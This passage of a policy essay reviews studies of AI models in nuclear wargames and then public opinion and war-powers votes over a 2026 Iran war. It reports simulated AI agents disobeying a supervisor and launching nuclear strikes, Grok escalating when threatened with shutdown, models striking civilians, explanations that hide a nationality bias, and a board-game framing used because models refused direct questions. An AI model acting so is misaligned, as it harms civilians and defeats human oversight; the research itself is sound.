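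In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They suspect that the objective caused the escalation, rather than a disposition in the models. But they ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot rule out the rival explanation, that the models learned to escalate from text full of coercive strategy. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

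If League and Dawson are right, a leader with a strong political bias could get biased advice from a neutral system just by telling it to win.

### One model, very different answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice on single decisions instead of simulating whole crises. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended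 nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

Part of the gap between that result and Payne's 95 per cent arises because each of his games offered many chances to use a nuclear weapon. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, which gives about 32 chances per game. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would still include it. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per choice. The rules, the deadlines and the opponent's behaviour presumably explain much of the remaining difference.

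Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the opposite extreme. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. According to the prompt, which contained nothing about civilians, the leadership expected to win and a launch would bring immediate victory. Five models launched in most runs under every condition. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much escalation depends on the set-up.

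| Simulation | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory wins | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | One move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 90 of 90 runs |

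Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios, including a feared first strike and a threat to the regime, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the jump.

Smaller changes also affect how often models escalate. In Touchent's scenario with the two sides evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They caution that this difference need not be a flaw, since the countries' real nuclear doctrines differ.

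It is also unclear whether models would make the same choices in a real crisis as they do when nothing is at stake. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that launched may just have been trying to play the game well. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but it is unknown whether this made them behave as they would in a real crisis.

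Human wargames have a similar weakness because, as League and Dawson point out, they push players strongly towards action in a way that real crises don't. The historical record is no better a baseline. States have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne notes that this record includes few great-power crises and that luck may have helped in some of them.

### Civilians on the other side

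Adding a new kind of target is also an escalation decision, and AI models differ widely in how often they make it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 and recorded their choice of targets. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' tolerance of civilian harm also grew during a conflict, from 16.5 to 27.7 on Drinkall's index of expected casualties. A ratifier who compared each proposal only with the one before might not notice this rise. Drinkall compares the models with one another, so his figures do not show whether human officers would have done better.

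The only published test of models from late 2026 appears to be Fitoussi's informal *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and models from the GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi families. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery in a crowded district is about to kill 1,000 of the player's citizens. Claude and GPT always refused to destroy it when doing so would kill three enemy civilians for every citizen saved. Grok struck in 41 per cent of cases even when the ratio was 30 to one. Many human ratifiers would probably reject some of Grok's strikes, and some might find Claude and GPT too reluctant.

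Fitoussi also swapped the countries' names and changed nothing else. With 1,000 civilians at risk on each side, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. Its explanations cited proportionality and the laws of war, but never the enemy's nationality. Twelve runs is a small sample, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. Still, a ratifier who relied on those explanations would have missed that the recommendation depended on the countries' names.

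### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that alarm about AI systems is premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They reran Rivera and colleagues' game without an initial conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They played ten games with each change meant to reduce escalation.

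They first lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They then restored it and tried three additions to the prompt, each under 50 words. One summarised research on how adversaries misread each other. Another told the model to use its private reasoning to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response. The last told it to think about ways to de-escalate.

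| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | just under 6 | 8% |
| Reasoning about risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reasoning about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear strikes disappeared altogether. Escalation did not: the score on the last day was 6.5, against 11.1 without any change.

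These effects are large for so little effort, and they weaken any claim that language models are bound to escalate. But they come from one small model, and the game does not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that always backed down would score very well. If one sentence can halve escalation, a different sentence can presumably raise it, as League and Dawson's instruction to win seems to have done. A ratifier therefore needs to know the prompt the staff gave the system as well as its output.

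### Advice, action and the missing approval step

In the games by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, the model's choice takes effect at once. Governments are more likely to use such systems as advisers, at least for now. Rivera and colleagues consider this safer, but warn that people who rely on the advice may follow it with little thought, so that the model would in practice make the decisions. How often people would reject a bad recommendation depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, which none of these simulations measures.

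Inconsistent advice is a problem even when the adviser is attentive. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A ratifier who sees only one answer cannot tell whether another run would have contradicted it. Showing her several runs would reveal the disagreement, but agreement does not prove good judgement. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

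No published study appears to have run one of these games with a rule that a model's move takes effect only if a person or legislature approves it. Players in Lamparth and colleagues' game could order forces not to fire without the president's approval, but they were not required to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 models in which some simulated agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. That is a reason to enforce any approval step outside the model, for example by withholding the means to act, instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt.

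Fitoussi included a parliament in one scenario, but gave it no role in ratifying the AI's decisions. After a minor naval incident, all five models always chose a diplomatic protest over a response that carried a 10 per cent risk of war. He then added that parliament had voted to shut the AI down and replace it with equally competent diplomats if it de-escalated again. Four of the models still de-escalated almost every time, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. This parliament punished restraint, much as the hawks do in Baliga and colleagues' model of limited democracy, so the result does not show how Grok would respond to a parliament that could refuse an attack.

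Adding a real approval step would not be difficult. A model could propose each move, and a panel of officers, legislators or ordinary citizens could approve or refuse the escalatory ones. Researchers could then compare the results with games in which every proposal takes effect, and record which moves each kind of ratifier refuses and how often.

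## Do people restrain war when they bear its costs?

A panel of ordinary citizens would have an advantage over a panel of officers mainly if Kant was right that people who fight and pay for wars are slower to approve them. Researchers have tested this mostly with survey experiments. They describe the same war to randomly chosen groups, vary one cost between the groups, and compare the answers. Support usually falls when a cost becomes personal or visible. It is less clear that governments then start fewer wars, partly because they can shift the costs to people with little influence or to future taxpayers.

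### Legislators with sons of draft age

The most convincing evidence comes from actual votes by people with a personal stake. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares how members of the US Congress with draft-age sons and those with draft-age daughters voted on conscription between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. Across 140 roll calls and 2,287 legislators, those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, against an average of 58 per cent.

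Legislators were 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription one year after their youngest son became too old for the draft than they had been one year before. If having a son at risk had simply taught them how hard a draft is on families, its effect on their votes should have lasted. Self-interest therefore seems the better explanation, as Jackson and Morelli's theory would predict.

Two further results are less encouraging. On measures unrelated to the draft, legislators with sons at risk sided with well-known hawks as often as other legislators did, so they seem to have resisted the threat to their sons rather than the war itself. During the First World War, when conscription was popular, having a draft-age son made a legislator less likely to win re-election, so a personal stake in the war conflicted with dependence on voters.

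### Conscription

Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, asked whether the wider public reacts in the same way. A draft could raise or lower support, because it makes the burden of war more obvious but also suggests that the government considers the war important. In their survey experiment, Americans were less willing to support a war if the army would use conscripts, and the result held in several settings. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, reports that in this and similar surveys, a draft reduces support for war among those with the most to lose, people of draft age and their parents.

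The reaction also depends on political party and on fairness. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of bringing back the draft lowered support among Democrats but not among Republicans. The drop among Democrats was smaller if the draft would also spread the sacrifice more equally. Greater fairness can therefore weaken restraint by making a war more acceptable.

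Margulies found that conscription on its own did not restrain countries from starting conflicts. He studied 177 states from 1816 to 2011 and counted the militarised disputes that each one started. Countries with a larger share of their population under arms started more disputes. In his model, the United States of 2011 has a 22 per cent chance of starting a dispute involving force in a given year, and would have a 24.5 per cent chance with conscription. That difference is far smaller than the margin of error. He also found no restraining effect when he looked only at democracies.

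Countries that feel threatened may both draft more soldiers and get into more fights, which could hide any restraining effect of the draft. Margulies controls for several signs of threat but accepts that the problem remains. He also offers the simpler explanation that most drafts reach few people. Denmark conscripts about 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group, and more than 57 per cent of eligible American men legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. Students could often defer, while eligible African Americans were far less likely to get deferments. Conscript and volunteer armies begin to differ noticeably only when about 4 per cent of the population is in uniform, and the average is below 1 per cent.

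The rule for approving a war may also matter. In a theoretical model, Warren's *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War* finds that conscription leads to more wars than a volunteer army if a war needs only weak support, and to fewer if it needs strong support. A plausible reason is that a draft lets a small group of enthusiasts make everyone else fight for them, but a rule requiring broad support lets reluctant people block the war. If so, a draft would restrain war better when combined with a demanding ratification requirement.

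### Taxes and debt

The financial cost of war is easier to hide than conscription. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom about a hypothetical war, varying the type of conflict and whether taxes or borrowing would pay for it. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, they surveyed more than 5,000 people, and a war tax reduced support by 11 per cent on average and by up to 16 per cent. These are probably percentage points, since Kreps illustrated the larger figure in a Niskanen Center interview with a fall from about 50 to 35 per cent. Support fell in both countries and across party lines.

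A government could lose its majority after a drop of that size, whereas borrowing for the same war only postpones the bill. Adam Smith suspected in the eighteenth century that governments borrow to avoid losing support. Phenomenal World (2019) quotes his view that people facing sudden large tax rises "would soon be disgusted with the war". Kreps says President Lyndon Johnson delayed a tax for the Vietnam War partly because he feared this reaction, and that the United States has not had a war tax since. The George W. Bush administration cut taxes and paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq entirely with debt, as Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* points out.

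Voters do not always prefer borrowing to higher taxes when they are asked about it directly. In YouGov's *What are Britons willing to do to increase defence spending*, 61 per cent opposed raising the basic rate of income tax to fund defence, and 52 per cent opposed more borrowing. Ipsos' *Britons split on increased defence spending* reports that among those who wanted a larger defence budget, 35 per cent favoured higher taxes and only 15 per cent favoured extra borrowing. These polls are about defence budgets, and people may feel differently once a war has begun. Still, they suggest that borrowing shields a government from opposition mainly when nobody draws attention to it.

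A ratification requirement could fairly easily show voters what a war would cost them. The Bundestag already votes on a motion that states the cost of a deployment. If a ratification rule also required a dedicated tax, each voter would know roughly how much she would pay.

### Deaths, wounds and who suffers them

Kriner and Shen, in *Invisible Inequality* (2016), analysed more than 500,000 American combat casualties by where the soldiers came from. In the Second World War, rich and poor areas suffered about equally. Since then, the communities with the highest casualty rates have been poorer than the rest. The gap in median family income, in 2000 dollars, was about $5,500 in the Korean War, $8,200 in Vietnam and more than $11,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan. The data describe communities, not individual soldiers, although Kriner and Shen think the soldiers themselves were probably poorer too.

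In a 2011 poll of 1,010 Americans, 45 per cent believed that rich and poor areas were sharing war deaths equally. Kriner and Shen had tested whether learning otherwise changes people's opinion of a war. In September 2007, 62 per cent of people who had read that many of the dead came from poorer communities called the Iraq War a mistake, compared with 56 per cent of a control group. The effect was modest, but most Americans had made up their minds about Iraq by then.

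The effect on hypothetical wars was larger. *Uneven Sacrifice* (Steinbrenner 2011) describes a telephone survey in which people who heard only the number of American dead in past wars would accept an average of 28,206 casualties in a war with Iran. Those who also heard about the inequality would accept 16,923, or 40 per cent fewer. Few people have a considered view of how many deaths a war is worth, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. In another experiment, learning of the inequality lowered the number of casualties people would accept for three missions, but not for stopping ethnic cleansing in Darfur. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity* (Kriner and Shen 2014) reports that the effects were concentrated in states that had suffered high casualty rates in Iraq.

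Wounds affect people's judgement of a war much less than deaths do. In 2014, Kriner and Shen gave 337 people recruited online different facts about the war in Afghanistan and asked whether it had been a success. Of those who read that 2,312 Americans had died, 44 per cent said yes, compared with 59 per cent of those who read that 17,674 had been wounded. Raising the number of wounded to 217,674, by including brain injuries and psychological harm, made almost no difference. The groups were small and the sample was not representative, so the 15-point gap is a rough estimate. More than seven Americans were wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan for each one killed, so voters who look only at deaths miss much of the harm.

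Kriner and Shen hope that a public debate about unequal sacrifice would make the country more cautious. *Unequal Sacrifice*, a review in The Nation, called this faith in open discussion "profoundly naïve". The criticism is partly justified, because participants in an experiment all see the facts just before they answer, and no newspaper or campaign can ensure that for the public. A ballot or parliamentary motion comes closer, since it can state the expected deaths and injuries when people vote.

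### Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger

If deaths among their own troops reduce people's support for war, weapons that avoid those deaths should increase it. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this with drones in a 2015 report, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, and later in a book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. Their experiments compared support for drone strikes with support for other operations. Americans were more willing to back force when drones replaced ground troops.

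The cause of that difference is uncertain. People who read that a government has chosen drones may infer something else about the mission, such as that it would be especially dangerous for ground troops. Other researchers repeated the design in three survey experiments but told people that the weather had determined the choice, and support for the two kinds of attack was the same. Surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany found a preference for drones, but reminding people that drones protect soldiers did not significantly increase it. Drones may still make war easier to approve, but the effect of the weapon itself is probably smaller than the first experiments implied.

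Unmanned weapons might also make a crisis easier to contain. If an enemy shoots down a drone, there is no dead pilot to avenge, and wargames offer some evidence that this limits escalation. Unmanned weapons could therefore make it easier for leaders to approve a first strike, but also to refuse further strikes.

### Do leaders follow public opinion?

Public reluctance restrains a war only if it affects the people who decide. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this on members of the Israeli parliament in "Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies" (2020). They described a crisis and varied what the legislators read about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. In separate experiments, Israeli and American voters gave security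 policy about as much weight as economic policy when choosing between parties or candidates, so public opinion also affects who holds office.

This is good evidence that accountability affects decisions, but it can encourage the use of force as well as restrain it. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials in policy roles, varying the level of public support for a nuclear strike. High public support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It had less influence on their willingness to endorse retaliation for a nuclear attack.

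An adversary without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate with them, so the British or American public would suffer relatively little of the harm from such a strike, and the people bombed would suffer nearly all of it. A public vote may be least reliable as a restraint in such cases. The officials were judging hypothetical scenarios and might be more cautious with a real order. But a ratification requirement that gives the public more influence will also give more weight to public enthusiasm, including enthusiasm for using nuclear weapons.

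### When voters want the war

Glaeser gives several reasons why enthusiasm for war is common. Leaders often become much more popular after they declare war, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. In his model this support can be rational, because replacing a leader during a war is disruptive even if the war was a mistake. The timing of a vote therefore matters, since voters who would have refused a war in advance may support it a week after it starts, when they can no longer choose to avoid it.

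Leaders can also exaggerate the threat. In another version of the model, politicians send false messages about a foreign country, and the public supports a war whose losses exceed its gains. This is more likely when the public trusts the government. Rhetoric can have some effect even without a false claim. In an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, language about symbolic threats to the nation raised support for attacking Iran's nuclear facilities.

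Pressure for war can come from a leader's political opponents. Glaeser found no solid evidence that American presidents between 1896 and 1975 went to war to win elections. He argues that opponents with little chance of having to lead the war pushed presidents towards it, as nationalists did before the war with Spain in 1898 and Republicans did before Korea and Vietnam. If a legislature shares the decision, some of these opponents get a vote they can use to block a war, but they can still attack a president who refuses to fight one.

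Supporting a war is also easier when somebody else fights it. Smith remarked that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers. Modern voters seem to care what soldiers think. According to *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, American support for an operation rests partly on the belief that the troops want to go. But that belief may be wrong, and a volunteer army makes it convenient to hold. Kriner and Shen found that people who thought soldiers enlisted for patriotic reasons were more likely to deny that poorer areas suffered more of the deaths.

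Wanting others to fight is not always irresponsible. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, in *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, surveyed 10,011 people in the United States and four western European countries and found strong support for Ukraine's sovereignty. Ukrainians are defending themselves against an invasion, so supporting them is very different from starting a war that other people must fight.

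### What does the public think of military AI?

None of these experiments asked people to approve a decision that an AI system had proposed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

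The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of military AI, and people with hawkish views were also more supportive, to a lesser degree. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system but barely predicted support for the six uses as a whole. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared falling behind an enemy that had it.

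Maven-style targeting, which includes human approval, is therefore well within what these publics accept. The survey predates the Iran war and the strike on Minab, which may have changed some minds. It also asked only whether each use was appropriate and didn't mention the costs of a war or who should consent to it. The results suggest that voters care whether a human decides, but they don't show whether voters care whom that human answers to.

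### Who has no vote?

Foreign civilians are the largest group harmed by a war without having a say in it. Voters give them some weight. *Casualties and Public Support for Military Conflict with North Korea* (Rich 2018) found that mentioning the human toll lowered American support for military action, even without explicitly mentioning American casualties. In *A Matter of Principle*, another survey experiment, Americans supported an intervention more when the local population consented to it, even when the mission was cheap and likely to succeed. But this sympathy depends on what voters hear, and American officials regularly claim that the local population welcomes their intervention.

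Future people cannot vote, though they inherit a war's debt, the care of its disabled veterans and, if the war is nuclear, the destruction. Kreps expects politicians to keep passing the financial cost to the next generation. A war tax would correct part of this by making present voters pay, but there is no comparable way to make them feel what a city's future inhabitants would lose if it were destroyed.

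Soldiers and their families can vote, but those who suffer most tend to have less influence. Before a lottery replaced selective conscription during the Vietnam War, death rates were higher in counties where elections were not close. Kriner found that people in places with high Vietnam casualties later reported less trust in the federal government, less interest in politics and lower turnout, even after he controlled for other differences. If the casualties caused these differences, war can further reduce the political influence of the people who have most reason to oppose another one.

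### Which costs have to be visible?

Of a war's burdens, deaths and taxes are the most likely to make voters refuse it, because both changed people's answers substantially when an experiment showed them prominently. Injuries and debt need more deliberate disclosure. A motion to approve a war should give the expected deaths, injuries and taxes before the fighting starts, because the public may already have rallied after the first strike. These figures should preferably come from a source that the leader does not control.

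Those figures also have to matter to enough voters, or to voters with enough influence, to put the ratifier's job at risk. A draft that takes one man in fifteen may leave most families indifferent, while a tax affects nearly everyone. Legislators who can keep their seats without the affected voters' support have little reason to listen to them, however clearly the motion states the costs.

If AI-driven warfare replaces soldiers with machines, the motion might list almost no troops at risk and almost no new taxes. It would then also need to state how many foreign civilians the campaign was likely to kill and how likely the enemy was to strike back at cities at home. The risk of retaliation would probably change more votes than the foreign deaths, because it appeals to self-interest.

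## Have war-powers votes restrained leaders, and would they reach decisions made by AI?

A motion that lists the costs of a war restrains a leader only if he has to put it to a vote and has to stop if he loses. A 1973 law in the United States was meant to secure both. In June 2026 both chambers of Congress used it to direct President Trump to withdraw from the war with Iran, and two weeks later he was bombing Iran again. Votes have sometimes worked better in parliamentary countries, where the leader needs the legislature's support to stay in office. But legislators wrote most of these rules with soldiers in mind, and a government could argue that the rules do not cover force used by machines. The American executive branch has already made a large part of that argument.

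### The War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto, during or soon after his bombing of Cambodia, which it had not approved. Under the law, a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must stop the fighting if Congress has not authorised it within 60 days of the day he submits the report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier. He can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops, but only if he certifies that their safety requires it. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that a president who takes the full 48 hours to report gets 62 days before any extension.

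Section 5(c) also requires the president to remove the forces sooner if both chambers direct him to by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber and never goes to the president, so he cannot veto it.

The Supreme Court undermined this power in 1983, in an immigration case called INS v. Chadha. A statute let either chamber overrule the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country, and the House had used it against Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but is not presented to the president. The Court has never ruled on section 5(c), and some scholars think it could survive. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, writes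 that the conventional view is that it is probably unconstitutional.

Congress responded by creating a fast track in the Senate for joint resolutions, which have the force of law but which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. With everyone present, ending a war against the president's wishes now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218, so 34 senators can keep a war going. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the bias that matters has shifted from that of the middle senator to that of the senator who is 67th most reluctant to fight, who usually belongs to the president's own party.

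Chadha did not affect the 60-day limit, because the limit requires no further vote. Its weakness is that nobody outside the executive branch has reliably decided when the clock starts or stops. Courts have dismissed lawsuits over it without ruling on whether the president broke the law. According to Anderson, the Reagan, Clinton, Obama and Biden administrations all interpreted the statute so that the limit did not apply to what they were doing.

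### An authorisation with no end date

The War Powers Resolution's time limit no longer applies once Congress authorises a war, so a loosely worded authorisation can leave a president freer than having none. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised force against whoever the president determined had planned, committed or aided them, and against anyone who had harboured those people. The text named no enemy or country and set no expiry date.

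The George W. Bush and Obama administrations read the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force as also covering "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it. In 2014 Obama applied it to Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it. In 2016 his administration extended the authorisation to all of al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist in its present form in 2001. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 times that presidents had cited the authorisation by 2016, for action in 14 countries. Officials in the first Trump administration suggested that it might cover Iran because of past contacts between Iran and some al-Qaeda members, though the administration did not rely on it when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

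This was prior authorisation without the limits that make it tolerable. Most of today's members of Congress never voted on it, and those who did could hardly have judged the case for a war in Syria 13 years later.

### What happened when the clock ran out on Iran

Trump did not ask Congress for authorisation before the first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, although Just Security noted that his administration had been threatening force for weeks. He sent the 48-hour report on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. On the deadline, he wrote to congressional leaders that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that there had been no exchange of fire since, and that the hostilities "have terminated" (Roll Call, 2026).

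This was a weak argument. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and on 19 April American forces fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable its engine. The law also covers imminent hostilities, and Trump was threatening to resume the war at any moment. Earlier presidents had treated separate clashes as separate conflicts, each with its own clock, but Anderson observes that they generally did so when they could plausibly claim to expect no further fighting. In a letter from Senator Kelly's office (2026), senators objected to Trump's reasoning and asked him to publish the Justice Department opinion behind it.

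The ceasefire began on the 39th day, so the deadline probably did not cause it, but the law may have influenced what came next. When the navy began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz on 4 May, officials described the mission as defensive, temporary and separate from the war. Past administrations had used all three descriptions to argue that the deadline did not apply to an operation. Anderson calls this "conspicuous compliance" and thinks presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations to make such claims believable.

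Fighting resumed on 7 July. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated 10 July, which his administration regarded as starting a new 60-day period, Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters. If every ceasefire allows a new period, a president can keep fighting indefinitely without authorisation by pausing at least every 60 days. Even by the administration's count, the second period ended in early September, and Congress had still not authorised the war.

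### The votes

By 19 November, Congress had voted 21 times on war powers over Iran, six times in the House and 15 in the Senate, according to a New York Times count cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026). The early votes failed narrowly. At least one senator then changed sides because of the deadline. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, did so at the end of April, saying that fighting past it was unlawful.

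On 23 June, the Senate approved a concurrent resolution that the House had passed three weeks earlier. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reports that this was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law. The next day, the Senate rejected another measure after key Republicans switched sides, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects measure to restrict Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

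The House passed a new directive on 23 July with the help of four Republicans (CBS News, *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*, 2026), but the Senate rejected a separate measure soon afterwards. A Senate resolution failed by one vote on 24 September. The one absent Democrat could only have tied the vote, and Vice President Vance could then have broken the tie (DeCamp, *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The House had passed another resolution on 15 September, which the Senate voted down two weeks after the midterm elections (Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026).

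| Date (2026) | Chamber | For ending the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 May | Senate | 50 | 47 | A joint resolution cleared its first procedural step |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 | Concurrent resolution passed |
| 23 June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Same resolution passed |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | A new concurrent resolution passed |
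| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 | Failed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | The House's September resolution failed |

### What the votes changed

The votes did not stop the war. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) reports that Trump refused to withdraw after the June directive, declared the ceasefire over and reinstated the blockade. By November, according to Senator Tim Kaine, dozens of American troops had been killed and hundreds injured.

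The votes did weaken the president's legal position. In a 1952 case about Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A resolution that is not law can still be evidence of that will. It also undermines one of the executive branch's main arguments, that Congress has accepted two centuries of unauthorised presidential force by not objecting. Some judges have suggested that they might hear a war-powers case if Congress as a whole had clearly opposed the president. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, is now asking a court to declare the war unconstitutional. The group still has to show that the war has concretely injured it. Anderson considers this requirement a serious obstacle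 for most plaintiffs, though a smaller one for soldiers sent to fight.

Congress can restrain a president more effectively by withholding money than through war-powers votes. It ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973 by forbidding the government to spend money on it. A president can veto a funding ban too, but that is harder when the same bill keeps the government open. Current federal funding runs out on 11 December, and Republicans need Democratic votes in the Senate to renew it. Democrats propose to bar spending on offensive operations against Iran, including the blockade, unless Congress authorises them. In return, they would help to pay for new munitions. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026) reports that White House officials are taking part in the talks and that some Republicans are sympathetic.

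This is far from certain to work. Nicastro (2026), in *The Democrats Prepare to Cave on Iran*, quotes senior Democrats who would rather wait than risk a government shutdown. The draft also lets the military continue defensive operations, and Trump has repeatedly called the whole war defensive. A deal could backfire, because the executive branch and some judges have treated military funding as implied consent to a war. Waiting for the new Congress in January would not remove the problem. Democrats will control both chambers, but Anderson (2026) calculates in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will still be well short of the votes to override a veto.

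The November vote is the most discouraging for Kant's argument. Many Republicans had conceded that they lost their majorities partly because of the war, yet only three voted to end it, fewer than in September. Thom Tillis, who was not seeking re-election, had voted for the September resolution but not this one. A plausible explanation is that most Republican legislators fear their own party's voters more than the general public. Anderson notes that opposition to the war grew in the spring after Trump-backed challengers had beaten several Republican incumbents, who then had less to lose by defying him. If this explanation is right, many of these ratifiers answer to a minority that favours the war, much like the leader of a limited democracy in Baliga and colleagues' model.

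### Germany and Britain

In 1994, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure. The government submits a motion, which the Bundestag can accept or reject but not amend. In an emergency, the government may act first, but it must then seek approval without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the government must bring the troops home. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later. The court enforced the rule in 2008, when it held that the government had broken it by sending surveillance aircraft crews to Turkey without a vote during the 2003 Iraq war.

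The emergency procedure has a gap for operations that end before parliament can vote. In February 2011, German military aircraft evacuated people from the Libyan desert in a few hours. The government never asked for approval, and in 2015 the court ruled that it did not have to, because the operation was over before the Bundestag could have voted. The government only had to inform the Bundestag afterwards. That is sensible for a rescue, but under the same reasoning parliament would have no vote on an automated strike that lasts ten minutes and would only be told about it afterwards.

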